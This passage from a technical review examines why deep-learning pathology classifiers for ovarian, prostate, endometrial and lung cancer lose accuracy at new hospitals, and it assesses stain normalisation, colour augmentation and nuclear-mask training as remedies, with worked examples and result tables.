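In *Deep Learning-Based Diagnosis of Epithelial Ovarian Cancer from Whole-Slide Histopathology Images*, Chun, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on UNI's embeddings to recognise the five histotypes, a group of rare carcinomas and normal tissue. They used 319 slides from 152 patients at four hospitals in Seoul, but using slides from several hospitals does not make a study an external validation. At the higher of two magnifications, the classifier was right for 92% of slides and 90% of patients.

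Chun and colleagues kept each patient's slides together but divided the patients at random, so all four hospitals could supply both training and test patients. They also scanned every slide on the same model of scanner. The test set held a tenth of the patients, about 15 people across six cancer classes. They could have used the same slides to measure the drop in performance at a new hospital by training on three hospitals and testing on the fourth.

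The external test used 467 slides of high-grade serous carcinoma from 196 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas. The classifier identified the histotype correctly in 79.4% of the slides and 89.8% of the patients. UNI's training data did not include the archive, so these patients were new to the encoder too. Most of the slides must also have looked different from the Seoul slides, which all came from paraffin blocks. The archive has only 107 ovarian slides from paraffin blocks, so at least 360 of the 467 showed frozen tissue.

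But a test on one histotype can reveal only missed cases, so a classifier that called every tumour high-grade serous would score 100%. This is a concern here because the archive's slides required the lower-magnification version of the model, which had an F1 score of 0.34 for high-grade serous slides from Seoul. A hospital offset that pushed all predictions towards high-grade serous carcinoma would have raised its score on the archive. The researchers would need outside slides of the other histotypes to rule this out.

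### Treatment response on tissue microarrays

Predicting how a patient will respond to treatment is harder than naming the histotype, because pathologists do not know which features to look for. In *Predicting Ovarian Cancer Treatment Response in Histopathology using Hierarchical Vision Transformers*, Breen, Allen and colleagues (2023) tried to predict whether patients would benefit from treatment that included bevacizumab, a drug that blocks the growth of blood vessels. They had 282 slides from 78 patients, 53 of whom had responded.

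Cross-validation accuracy was initially 89.7%, even though the researchers had kept each patient's slides in the same fold. They then mapped the attention weights and found that, on some slides, the model gave more weight to the blank background than to the tissue. After they removed the background more carefully, accuracy fell to 61.0% and balanced accuracy was 60.2%, so almost 29 points of the original accuracy had come from the background. The competition's organisers had published a similarly high accuracy of 88.2% for their own model, which did no better than guessing on an independent test set.

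The final test used 180 tissue microarray cores. The model classified 35% of them correctly, and a second model with a different encoder classified 55% correctly. The cores came from the same centre as the training slides, so the low accuracy cannot be due to a new hospital. The difference was the kind of specimen, since the training slides averaged 91 large regions of tissue each and each core filled only one.

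If 35% of the cores came from responders, a model that predicted a response for every core would score 35% without using the images, so an accuracy of 35% does not necessarily mean that the model had learned the relationship backwards. No team in the competition did better than chance on the cores. The model may have learned little real signal from its training data, since its AUCs ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 in the five rounds of cross-validation.

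### Agreement among pathologists

Whether an accuracy of about 80% is good enough depends partly on how accurate pathologists are. They are estimated to agree on about 80% of single H&E slides, but agreement is different from accuracy. If two pathologists are each right on 89% of slides and make their errors independently, both are right on 0.89², or 79%, of slides, so 80% agreement could mean an individual accuracy of nearly 90%. Individual accuracy would be lower if the same slides mislead both pathologists in the same way, which is likely for tumours with ambiguous features.

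Other studies report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Asadi-Aghbolaghi and colleagues cite values of 0.54 to 0.67 for pathologists without specialist training in gynaecological cancer. The percentage agreement that corresponds to a given kappa depends on the mix of histotypes. High-grade serous carcinoma usually makes up 70% of cases, and two people guessing in the usual proportions would agree 52% of the time.

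| Mix of histotypes | Chance agreement | Agreement at κ = 0.54 | Agreement at κ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual shares | 52% | 78% | 84% |
| Five equal shares | 20% | 63% | 74% |

The usual histotype shares give a range around 80%, so the two estimates of agreement are consistent. A percentage from a clinic should not be compared directly with a balanced accuracy, because most tumours in a clinic are high-grade serous, while balanced accuracy counts all five histotypes equally.

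Some studies found less agreement. Pulido and Arias-Mendoza cite 60% agreement from 1984 and, from more recent work, a kappa of 0.34 for high-grade serous carcinoma. In 1984, pathologists still treated low-grade and high-grade serous carcinoma as grades of one disease.

On the Calgary patients, Boschman's network had a kappa of 0.75 with the reference diagnosis, above the range for general pathologists. This is encouraging, but the two results are not directly comparable, because the pathologists had read different slides and their kappa measured agreement with each other, not with a reference. In a direct comparison, the model, general pathologists and specialists would all diagnose the same slides from a new hospital, and their answers would be checked against diagnoses confirmed with antibody stains. Pathologists can also order those stains when they are unsure, so their accuracy on a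 single H&E slide understates their accuracy in practice.

Models and pathologists could be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. The five Leeds hold-out slides that the classifier truly misclassified showed the typical features of their histotypes, and the pathologists could not explain the errors. In cross-validation, however, the 42 misclassified endometrioid slides all had features that could also confuse a person. A pathologist using the model as a second opinion could easily overrule it on a typical tumour, but both might be wrong on an ambiguous one.

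## Tests at new hospitals in other cancers and in clinical use

The ovarian classifiers from Leeds did worse on one outside collection and better on another, and their AUC was less affected than their balanced accuracy. Results in other cancers are just as mixed. *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* (Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of PANDA, the grading competition that later supplied the slides for PANDA-PLUS-Bench. In *AI-based histopathology image analysis reveals a distinct subset of endometrial cancers*, Darbandsari, Farahani and colleagues (2024) classified womb-lining tumours from 26 Canadian hospitals. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer*, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) predicted mutations in EGFR, a gene that determines which drug a lung cancer patient should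 receive first.

| Study | Measure | Training hospitals, new patients | New hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulten and colleagues | Agreement on grade (weighted kappa) | 0.931 | 0.862 (US), 0.868 (Stockholm) |
| Bulten and colleagues | Benign biopsies recognised | 92.9% | 75.2% (US), 84.3% (Stockholm) |
| Darbandsari and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | 89.4% | 79.8% (British Columbia), 66.3–88.5% (26 hospitals) |
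| Darbandsari and colleagues | AUC | 0.95 | 0.88 (British Columbia), 0.88–0.95 (26 hospitals) |
| Campanella and colleagues | AUC | 0.847 | 0.772–0.884, depending on the site and scanner |

### Prostate grading in Europe and the United States

PANDA's 1,290 developers trained their algorithms on 10,616 biopsies from Radboud in the Netherlands and the Karolinska Institute in Sweden. The organisers then ran the algorithms of 15 selected teams on 741 biopsies from the United States and 330 from Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. Other laboratories had prepared and scanned these slides, which the teams could not access.

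The algorithms placed each biopsy in one of six categories, benign or grade group 1 to 5. Quadratically weighted kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of the number of grades between the two answers:

κ = 1 − (average squared disagreement) / (average squared disagreement expected by chance)

The denominator of kappa depends on the mix of grades. If the algorithm and the reference assign grades in the same proportions, the denominator is twice the variance of the grades. The US set had few high-grade tumours, so its grades varied less and the same errors would produce a lower kappa. The published grade counts allow a rough correction, with benign biopsies counted as grade 0.

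| Test set | Variance of grades | Kappa | Implied average squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 3.04 | 0.931 | 0.42 |
| United States | 1.67 | 0.862 | 0.46 |
| Stockholm | 2.47 | 0.868 | 0.65 |

By this estimate, most of the fall in kappa on the US slides comes from the mix of grades, but the algorithms did grade less accurately in Stockholm. The assumption of equal proportions is only approximate because the algorithms tended to assign higher grades than the pathologists. The true disagreement on the US slides is therefore probably somewhat larger.

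The mix of grades cannot explain the false alarms, because only benign biopsies count towards them. The algorithm with median balanced accuracy labelled about 63 of the 254 benign US biopsies as cancer. Bulten and colleagues suggest that the slides differed from the training data and that the teams had chosen their thresholds using only slides from the training hospitals. A hospital offset towards cancer would cause more false alarms, but it should also have raised the share of tumours detected. That share fell from 99.7% to 98.6% in the US and 97.7% in Stockholm. The differences amount to a few biopsies, so they are weak evidence of anything beyond an offset.

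Differences in labelling are an unlikely cause. When European specialists regraded US biopsies and American specialists regraded European ones, their majority votes agreed closely with the original reference grades (weighted kappas of 0.939 and 0.943).

Twenty general pathologists graded 237 of the US cases, and their average agreement with the specialists was 0.820, compared with 0.828 for the algorithms. The algorithms missed fewer cancers, 1.9% on average compared with 7.3% for the pathologists, but they raised more false alarms. The median algorithm classified 25% of benign cases as cancer, compared with 5% for the median pathologist.

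### Endometrial cancer at 26 hospitals

Darbandsari and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish two molecular types of endometrial cancer. One type has an abnormal p53 protein and a poor outlook. The other, called NSMP, has no specific molecular profile and is the most common type. The researchers used training data from 146 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas and 222 from Tübingen, Germany, and normalised the stain colours.

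The first external set, from British Columbia, consisted of tissue microarray cores, so the loss of almost ten points there reflects a change in specimen type as well as hospital. The second set had whole slides from 614 patients at 26 hospitals. Its range of 66.3 to 88.5% appears to be across models rather than hospitals. Separate scores for each hospital would have been very imprecise, with an average of only 24 patients per hospital.

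A poor threshold explains much of the lowest score, 66.3%. If a model's outputs are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, an AUC of 0.88 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 80% at the best threshold. Every model had an AUC of at least 0.88, so on this assumption a poor threshold lowered the worst model's score by at least 13 points. The classifiers also labelled only 6% of NSMP tumours as p53-abnormal in this set, compared with 18% in the training cohort and 20% in British Columbia, which suggests their predictions had shifted towards NSMP.

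Some of the model's apparent errors probably reflected real differences between tumours. In the 26-hospital set, 63% of patients with NSMP tumours that the model classified as p53-abnormal were alive without progression after five years, compared with 89% of other NSMP patients. In British Columbia, sequencing found p53 mutations in eight of 39 such tumours, although their antibody stains had looked normal.

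### EGFR mutations in lung cancer

Campanella and colleagues built EAGLE by fine-tuning a foundation model on 5,174 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Its AUC was 0.847 on other patients from that hospital and 0.870 on 1,484 external images, so its performance does not seem to have dropped at new hospitals.

However, slides from Mount Sinai, also in New York, raise the external average. The researchers scanned these slides on up to three machines and counted each scan. Mount Sinai supplied more than half of the 1,484 images and had the highest AUCs, 0.870 to 0.884. The AUC was 0.808 in Munich and 0.772 in Gothenburg, though these sets had only 76 images and 95 slides, respectively.

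The internal average also combines a score of 0.90 for primary lung tumours with one of 0.75 for metastases. The Gothenburg slides all came from lung surgery, so 0.90 is the fairer comparison, and the score fell by about 0.13 from that level. If a new hospital sends mostly primary tumours, a model can appear to transfer well even if it does worse there on every kind of tumour.

### Shortcuts that perfect staining would not remove

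In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (2026), Dawood, Branson and colleagues looked for a different cause of failure. Their study, led from the University of Warwick, covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. They trained models to predict biomarkers, such as mutations and hormone receptors, then tested the models within groups of patients who had the same tumour grade or the same status for a related biomarker.

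Mutations in the gene BRAF are common in colorectal cancers with microsatellite instability, a defect in DNA repair. A model can therefore predict the mutation fairly well by detecting the instability. Its accuracy falls when all the patients in the test have unstable tumours, because instability no longer separates those with the mutation from those without it. Doctors use different drugs for the two biomarkers, so confusing the biomarkers could lead to the wrong treatment.

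A model can fail at a new hospital even when differences in staining play no part. Suppose a mutation leaves no visible trace, and the training hospital treats equal numbers of high-grade and low-grade tumours. There, 80% of the high-grade tumours and 20% of the low-grade tumours have the mutation. A model that identifies grade perfectly and predicts the mutation in every high-grade tumour and no low-grade tumour will be right 80% of the time. Among high-grade tumours, it gives every patient the same answer, so its AUC is 0.5. At a second hospital, where half the tumours of each grade have the mutation, its accuracy falls to 50%.

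The slides at the two hospitals could have identical colours, thickness and sharpness, so stain normalisation would have nothing to correct. This is a concept shift, because only the link between image and mutation has changed.

Dawood and colleagues give figures for endometrial cancer in replies to reviewers, published in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*. They trained two models on embeddings from the foundation model TITAN. One predicted only mutations in TP53, the gene for p53, and the other predicted these along with other biomarkers. The table gives the models' AUCs for TP53 mutations on The Cancer Genome Atlas, which they were trained on, and on CPTAC, a separate American collection.

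| Test patients | One biomarker | Several biomarkers |
|---|---|---|
| The Cancer Genome Atlas, all tumours | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| The Cancer Genome Atlas, high-grade only | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| CPTAC, all tumours | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| CPTAC, high-grade only | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Grade and TP53 mutation were linked differently in CPTAC, and Dawood and colleagues attribute the larger losses there to this difference. The slides also came from other laboratories, so differences in laboratory technique may have contributed. The score of an earlier model without TITAN fell from 0.70 to 0.36 on high-grade tumours. A model that relied on grade alone would score about 0.5 among tumours of the same grade, so the 0.36 must be due to some other misleading feature or to chance.

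A model's AUC can be lower within one grade even if the model isn't using a shortcut. If a mutation makes nuclei larger and more irregular, those changes also raise the grade, so comparing only tumours of the same grade removes part of the real signal. But a model still has to improve on the grade a pathologist has already assigned. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that the advantage was small on some tasks, with accuracy just over 80% for the models and around 75% for grade alone.

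Like hospital signatures, this problem should affect models that predict mutations more than models that identify ovarian histotypes. For example, the growth patterns linked to BRCA mutations can also occur in tumours without those mutations.

### An approved system in three English hospitals

Paige Prostate, a commercial system trained on slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering, is a more encouraging case. The FDA has approved its cancer-detection module as a second reader, and the system has regulatory marks for use in the UK and Europe. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) followed the system's introduction at NHS hospitals in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol. Two of the hospitals used Philips scanners and the third a Hamamatsu, and nobody adjusted the system to any of them.

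The study included 1,613 cases, and pathologists used the system for 1,049 of them. In one phase, they recorded their diagnosis before seeing the system's output. In a later phase, they could see it from the start. The table shows the system's own accuracy for whole cases, with suspicious but inconclusive findings counted as positive.

| Hospital | Positive cases detected, output seen afterwards | Benign cases recognised, output seen afterwards | Positive cases detected, output seen from the start | Benign cases recognised, output seen from the start |
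|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96.7% | 59.0% | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| B | 96.4% | 76.9% | 100% | 82.4% |
| C | – | – | 95.3% | 100% |

The system detected at least 95% of positive cases at every hospital. It missed 17 across both phases: 15 inconclusive findings and two definite cancers. False alarms were more common, partly because a single flagged slide makes the whole case positive. Each case had about nine slides, so if the system wrongly flagged 3% of benign slides independently, it would flag 24% of benign patients (1 − 0.97⁹).

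One weakness of the accuracy figures is that the reference was the pathologist's final diagnosis, which was made with the system's help. At hospitals A and B together, the system recognised 66% of benign cases when pathologists saw its output afterwards and 87% when they saw it from the start. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, although Browning and colleagues cite the small number of benign cases. Pathologists may have been more inclined to agree with an output they had already seen. They also ordered antibody stains for fewer patients in the later phase, which left less independent evidence for checking the system. But the proportions of cancer, inconclusive and benign diagnoses did not change significantly after the system's introduction, so any influence on the pathologists was probably limited.

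Pathologists changed 21 of 386 reports because of the output, and five of these changes could have affected treatment. The share of cases needing antibody stains fell at all three hospitals, for example from 39% to 24% at hospital A. Paige helped design the study and write the paper but did not analyse the data.

It was less clear that the system's grading transferred. Its agreement with pathologists' unaided grades, measured by unweighted kappa, was 0.51 at hospital A and 0.38 at hospital B, close to the agreement between general pathologists. These values are not comparable with PANDA's weighted kappa.

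The researchers excluded 47 of 1,660 cases (2.8%), including 14 (0.8%) because of problems with the AI platform. They excluded most of the others for administrative reasons, such as duplicate records and test entries. The share of slides that the system could not process is unknown, because the hospitals rescanned some slides and did not systematically record scanning failures.

Campanella and colleagues also tested EAGLE, which is not an approved product, on new cases as they arrived over four months in 2024. The results did not affect patients' care. On 197 primary tumours, the AUC was 0.890, and using thresholds chosen on earlier patients would have avoided 18 to 43% of rapid genetic tests. The trial took place at the hospital that had supplied the training slides, so it shows that the model still worked on later patients there but does not show that it would work at other hospitals.

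### Why an external score rarely identifies the cause

A new hospital has different patients, slide preparation and disease frequencies, and often different standards for the reference diagnosis. A model's score there reflects all four differences together. PANDA's organisers checked the reference diagnoses, but few other studies do even that.

The share of a model's cancer diagnoses that are correct depends on how common cancer is, even if the model's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. In PANDA's US set, 66% of biopsies had cancer, and about 88% of the median algorithm's cancer diagnoses were correct. If only 20% of biopsies had cancer, about half of its cancer diagnoses would be wrong at the same rates.

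A model can do worse at a new hospital by one measure and better by another. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Conventional Methods for NCCN Risk Stratification* lists results for a prostate model by Singhal and colleagues. Its accuracy fell from 89.4% internally to 83.1% on slides from the Karolinska Institute, while its kappa rose from 0.92 to 0.93.

Some tests described as external are only partly external. The review counts Singhal and colleagues' test on Radboud slides as external, but their paper, *A deep learning system for prostate cancer diagnosis and grading*, states that they trained their model on 3,586 biopsies from Radboud. *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection* criticises another group for calibrating its algorithm on slides from the new site before testing it there. That may be a sensible way to install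 a model, but the resulting score doesn't measure how the model performs at a new site before calibration.

Researchers also decide which slides to test. The protocol *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* excludes slides largely covered in pen marks, as well as first cuts that a pathologist considered unsuitable for diagnosis. Such exclusions can substantially change a model's measured performance. When Campanella and colleagues removed the slides with the most severe defects from their Cancer Genome Atlas test, EAGLE's AUC rose from 0.860 to 0.918.

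To find out why a model performs worse at an outside hospital, researchers would have to change one factor at a time. They could ask the training hospital's pathologists to relabel the outside slides, and reweight the results to match the training hospital's mix of diagnoses. They could then cut new sections from the outside tissue blocks and have the training hospital stain and scan them. Any remaining drop in performance would come from the patients themselves, or from fixation and embedding.

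## Trials of remedies that correct or vary colour

Colour is the easiest difference between hospitals to change after scanning. Researchers change it in two main ways. Stain normalisation recolours every image to match a reference, while stain augmentation varies the colours at random during training so that the model learns to ignore them.

### Optical density

Each pixel of a scan records how much red, green and blue light passed through the tissue. These values do not fall in proportion to the amount of dye. If one layer of stain lets half the light through, a second identical layer lets through half of what is left, so the transmitted share falls from 1/2 to 1/4, not to zero. Taking the logarithm turns this into a scale on which layers add up:

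optical density = −log₁₀(I)

Here I is the share of light transmitted. One layer has a density of −log₁₀(0.5) = 0.301, and two have a density of 0.602.

According to the Beer–Lambert law, optical density is proportional to the amount of absorbing substance in the light's path. *Quantification of histochemical staining* (Ruifrok, 2001) applies the law to tissue, where the amount of stain determines the density at the wavelengths the stain absorbs. The density of a pixel containing both haematoxylin and eosin is the sum of the two stains' densities.

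### Macenko and Reinhard normalisation

Haematoxylin and eosin absorb red, green and blue light in different proportions. These proportions also vary with the dye's manufacturer, storage and method of application. Macenko, Niethammer and colleagues, in *A Method for Normalizing Histology Slides for Quantitative Analysis* (2009), estimate them separately for each slide. Normalising to a reference slide then takes five steps:

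1. Convert every pixel to optical densities and discard those below 0.15, which are nearly blank.
2. Find the two stain directions. If a pixel's three densities are its coordinates, pixels with only haematoxylin lie along one line from the origin, pixels with only eosin lie along another, and mixtures lie in between. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, finds the plane that best fits the points. The stain directions are the extreme angles within that plane, or more exactly the 1st and 99th percentiles, which are less sensitive to noise.
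3. Separate the stain amounts by calculating how much of each dye would produce the pixel's densities.
4. Scale the amounts so that the 99th percentile for each dye, a stand-in for the maximum, equals that of the reference.
5. Combine the scaled amounts with the reference's stain directions, and convert the densities back to colours.

In StainTools, an open-source version, the user supplies the reference image.

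The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density per unit of haematoxylin, new slide | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Density per unit of eosin, new slide | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Density of one pixel, new slide | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Density per unit of haematoxylin, reference | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Density per unit of eosin, reference | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Density of the pixel after normalisation | 0.545 | 0.61 | 0.42 |

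The pixel must contain 0.5 units of haematoxylin and 0.2 of eosin, since 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.32 for red, and these amounts also fit the other two colours. If the 99th percentile for haematoxylin is 1.0 on the new slide and 1.5 on the reference, and the eosin percentiles are equal, the haematoxylin amount rises to 0.75. The new density for red is then 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.545, so the pixel transmits 29% of the red light instead of 48%.

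Reinhard normalisation is simpler and does not separate the dyes. It converts the image to a colour space with one value for brightness, one for blue–yellow and one for red–green, then matches the mean and standard deviation of each to the reference:

new value = (old value − slide mean) × (reference SD / slide SD) + reference mean

A slide's average colour depends on its tissue as well as its stain, so using averages to correct colour can cause errors. Suppose a colour value is 1 for nuclei and 0 for everything else, and a slide has 20% nuclei while the reference has 60%. The formula changes the slide's nuclei from 1 to 1.58 and its other tissue from 0 to 0.36, even if both slides were stained identically in the same laboratory. Macenko's method would leave this slide almost unchanged because it uses extreme values instead of averages.

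Newer methods train a generative network, such as CycleGAN, to redraw images from one laboratory in the style of another. Shin, You and colleagues (2021), in *Style transfer strategy for developing a generalizable deep learning application*, used CycleGAN because their ovarian cancer classifier, developed on public images, performed very poorly on outside images. *Staining normalization in histopathology* compares four generative and four traditional methods on colon, kidney and skin tissue from the same blocks, stained by 66 laboratories. Other causes of variation were constant, so the collection isolates the effect of staining.

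### Stain augmentation

In stain augmentation, researchers randomly change the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of training patches, or the estimated amounts of the two dyes, but keep the diagnosis the same. Slides from a new hospital then need no colour correction if their colours fall within the range used in training.

In the earlier shortcut example, if augmentation varied the colours so much that they no longer indicated the hospital, only nuclear size would be useful. The best rule would then be right 84% of the time in all three tests, instead of 93%, 72% and 51%. A researcher who tested only at the training hospitals would see accuracy fall by nine points and might conclude that augmentation was harmful.

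It is difficult to choose how much augmentation should vary colour. If two hospitals' slides differ in hue by 10% and augmentation changes the hue by at most 2% either way, a network can still tell the two sets of slides apart. Very large changes can hide differences that matter for diagnosis, such as unusually dark nuclei.

### Trials within one hospital and between hospitals

Boschman tested eight normalisation algorithms on slides of ovarian cancer and pleural cancer (cancer of the lining of the lungs). Normalisation did not consistently help when the training and test slides came from the same centre. On slides from other centres, it raised the AUC by 0.25 for ovarian cancer and 0.21 for pleural cancer. The trials also appeared as a journal article, *The utility of color normalization for AI-based diagnosis* (2022).

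These are very large gains. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so the ovarian networks must have scored 0.75 or less without normalisation. Shifting every case's score by the same amount would not have lowered the AUC, so the colour differences probably also disrupted the ranking of cases.

Results varied between the normalisation algorithms. Training on a mixture of images normalised by three of them gave more consistent improvements at outside centres. This is partly a form of augmentation, because the mixture exposes the network to several colour styles.

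The test on prostate slides in PANDA-PLUS-Bench is closer to Boschman's single-centre trials. Ebbert and Della Corte changed the colours only when computing embeddings, with encoders that were already trained. Random changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue reduced accuracy on new slides by 0.5 to 3 percentage points. For the two Phikon models, Macenko normalisation and random changes to the stain amounts shifted accuracy by less than 2.7 points. The gap between known and new slides changed by less than six points for five of the seven models.

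Ebbert and Della Corte conclude that changes at this stage cannot undo shortcuts learned in pre-training. But all nine slides came from one hospital, so normalisation had few differences between laboratories to remove. Random colour changes were also unlikely to help, because a frozen encoder cannot learn from them.

The lung tumours that Lin and colleagues had stained twice provide a stricter test of colour correction. Neither traditional colour adjustment nor CycleGAN improved the networks' near-chance results on the other batch. One likely reason is that recolouring cannot recover nuclear detail that the darker staining had hidden.

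Normalisation can also make a model worse at a new hospital. Schwarzmann, Stöhr and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted histomorphological stratification of endometrial cancer*, trained classifiers on two American collections to recognise four molecular types of womb-lining cancer and non-tumour tissue. They tested them on 289 cases from Erlangen, Germany. With UNI as the encoder, the average AUC was 0.761 without Macenko normalisation and 0.688 with it. With CTransPath, an older tissue encoder, it fell from 0.753 to 0.701. (One sentence in the paper says that normalisation helped CTransPath, which contradicts these figures.)

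Boschman's trials predate most pathology foundation models, which may explain part of the disagreement. An encoder trained on slides from many laboratories may already handle ordinary differences in stain, so it would gain less from normalisation but could still be harmed by the errors normalisation introduces.

### Seven variants on ovarian slides

Breen and colleagues tried seven ways of preparing slides for ResNet50, the encoder trained on everyday photographs. Two used Reinhard or Macenko normalisation. Three used colour augmentation, with altered copies making the training set effectively 5, 10 or 20 times larger. The other two used Otsu thresholding, one with Macenko normalisation and one without. Otsu thresholding separates tissue from blank glass using a threshold chosen for each slide instead of one fixed value, and does not change colours.

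The table gives balanced accuracies from the appendix to Breen and colleagues' preprint.

| Preparation | Leeds cross-validation | Leeds hold-out | Transcanadian Study | OCEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 57.1% | 66.0% | 69.2% | 52.4% |
| Reinhard | 51.3% | 65.0% | 75.8% | 51.0% |
| Macenko | 57.8% | 63.0% | 74.5% | 45.9% |
| Otsu | 53.9% | 65.0% | 77.2% | 54.7% |
| Otsu and Macenko | 58.0% | 59.0% | 80.5% | 44.4% |
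| Augmentation, 5 times | 57.4% | 65.0% | 74.9% | 51.7% |
| Augmentation, 10 times | 59.1% | 64.0% | 76.1% | 51.1% |
| Augmentation, 20 times | 59.1% | 68.0% | 80.0% | 51.4% |

Every variant raised accuracy on the Canadian slides by more than five points, but this is weak evidence that colour correction helps. Otsu thresholding alone added eight points, more than either normalisation method alone. The baseline accuracy is also uncertain by about ten points either way, because the set has only 80 patients.

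On OCEAN, every variant except Otsu thresholding used alone did worse than the baseline, six of the seven in all. The losses from augmentation were at most 1.3 points, while the loss from Macenko normalisation was 6.5 points. Macenko normalisation also lowered the AUC from 0.868 to 0.837, so a poor threshold does not explain the whole loss. The method may work poorly on OCEAN's varied slides. On a slide of almost entirely dead tissue, for example, few pixels contain pure haematoxylin, so the extreme angles that the method uses may not correspond to the two dyes.

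None of the differences from the baseline was statistically significant in any of the four tests. However, Breen and colleagues tested significance by comparing the five classifiers from cross-validation, and a test on only five pairs can easily miss a real difference. On OCEAN, the 95% confidence intervals for the baseline (49.5 to 55.1%) and for Otsu with Macenko (40.7 to 48.3%) do not overlap. These intervals are probably too narrow, since some patients may have several slides, but Macenko normalisation may well have lowered performance.

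Breen and colleagues conclude that choosing a good encoder helps more than any of these preparations. The best ResNet50 variant scored below 13 of the 14 foundation models in every test. They did not try the seven variants with a foundation model.

### What colour correction misses and what it can erase

Slides from different hospitals also differ in texture, sharpness and file compression. Normalisation changes colour but does not sharpen blurred nuclei or remove compression marks, and Howard and colleagues could still identify hospitals after colour correction. A network can therefore use these remaining differences as a shortcut.

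Normalisation can also add misleading colour. In the Leeds experiment, it coloured areas with no tissue, such as blank glass and the edges of coverslips. Reinhard normalisation did this more than Macenko, and this made those patches harder for the classifier to ignore. The effect probably contributed to Reinhard having the lowest cross-validation score of all the variants.

The most serious risk is that normalisation removes information needed for diagnosis. Macenko and colleagues list four influences on a stain's intensity: the strength of the dye, the staining procedure, fading, and the amount of substance in the cells that binds the dye. Only the last is biological, but scaling every slide to the same 99th percentile of stain intensity removes differences from all four.

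Suppose one laboratory stains a low-grade and a high-grade tumour identically. The high-grade nuclei contain more DNA, so the 99th percentile for haematoxylin is 1.5 on that slide and 1.0 on the other. Normalisation that scales both values to a reference of 1.2 makes the nuclei on the two slides equally dark. The model can still compare nuclei within a slide, but it can no longer use the difference in darkness between the two patients' nuclei.

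A pale reference also weakens contrast within a slide. With a reference value of 0.4, nuclei on the low-grade slide with haematoxylin amounts of 0.5 and 1.0 end up at 0.2 and 0.4. Their ratio is unchanged, but the difference in density is less than half as large, and fine detail may disappear when the software rounds the colours to whole numbers.

### Training on nuclei instead of colour

Tomar, Binder and Kleppe, in *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?* (2024), directed training towards the shape and arrangement of nuclei. Another network first produces a mask of each training patch, a black-and-white image that shows only where the nuclei are. The classifier then trains on both the patch and its mask, and minimises

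L = λ‖z − z′‖² + BCE(y, ŷ) + BCE(y, ŷ′)

The embeddings of the patch and the mask are z and z′, and ŷ and ŷ′ are the predicted probabilities of tumour. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalises predictions that differ from the correct label y. The first term makes the two embeddings more similar. Since the mask has no colour or texture, the network has to rely more on what the two images share. The weight λ is 0 for the first five passes through the data and 1 after that.

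A patch and its mask look very different, so half the time the researchers blacked out everything in the patch except the nuclei, which made the embeddings easier to match. After training, the classifier needs only the ordinary image.

Tomar and colleagues trained networks to recognise tumour patches on slides from one Camelyon17 hospital at a time. They tested the networks on slides from the other four hospitals and on two sets from The Cancer Genome Atlas, one of breast tumours and one of tumours of six other organs. The table gives average accuracy per patch. "Augmented" means the researchers also varied colour and blur during training.

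| Training method | Other Camelyon17 hospitals | Other Camelyon17 hospitals, augmented | Breast tumours, augmented | Six other organs, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.4% | 85.5% | 71.7% | 65.6% |
| Macenko normalisation | 73.3% | 82.4% | 69.8% | 66.0% |
| RandStainNA (random reference colours) | 63.6% | 87.4% | 72.8% | 67.8% |
| L2D (a network generates varied images) | 77.8% | 89.1% | 75.1% | 69.1% |
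| Nuclear masks | 89.2% | 91.8% | 78.8% | 70.6% |

Augmentation alone raised accuracy at the other Camelyon17 hospitals by 23 points, and adding masks raised it by another six. Macenko normalisation helped networks trained without augmentation but lowered accuracy by three points when combined with it. Masks helped most where augmentation had helped least. For networks trained on data from one hospital, accuracy was 55.0% with ordinary training, 74.8% with augmentation and 90.4% with both augmentation and masks.

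Further tests support the explanation that these networks use nuclear shape. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers filled every nucleus with a uniform dark colour. When they erased the nuclei, the networks labelled almost no patches as tumour.

The Camelyon17 results come from only 50 annotated slides, and training ten networks per hospital does not increase that number. The experiments covered one task and used mainly one type of network. Results were less consistent with a small transformer, and most foundation models are transformers.

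Nobody has yet shown that nuclear masks help with ovarian histotypes. They might suit the distinction between low-grade and high-grade serous carcinoma, which depends heavily on the nuclei. Clear cell and mucinous carcinoma would be harder, because a nuclear mask leaves out clear cytoplasm and mucus. Laboratory preparation also affects how nuclei appear. Shah and colleagues found in their thyroid experiment that measured nuclear area changes with section thickness.

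## Trials of remedies that change the model's representation

Colour correction changes the image and can leave part of the hospital signature in place. Other methods change the embedding, so in principle they can remove traces of the hospital whatever their cause. It is difficult to do this without also removing information about the diagnosis.

### Adversarial training

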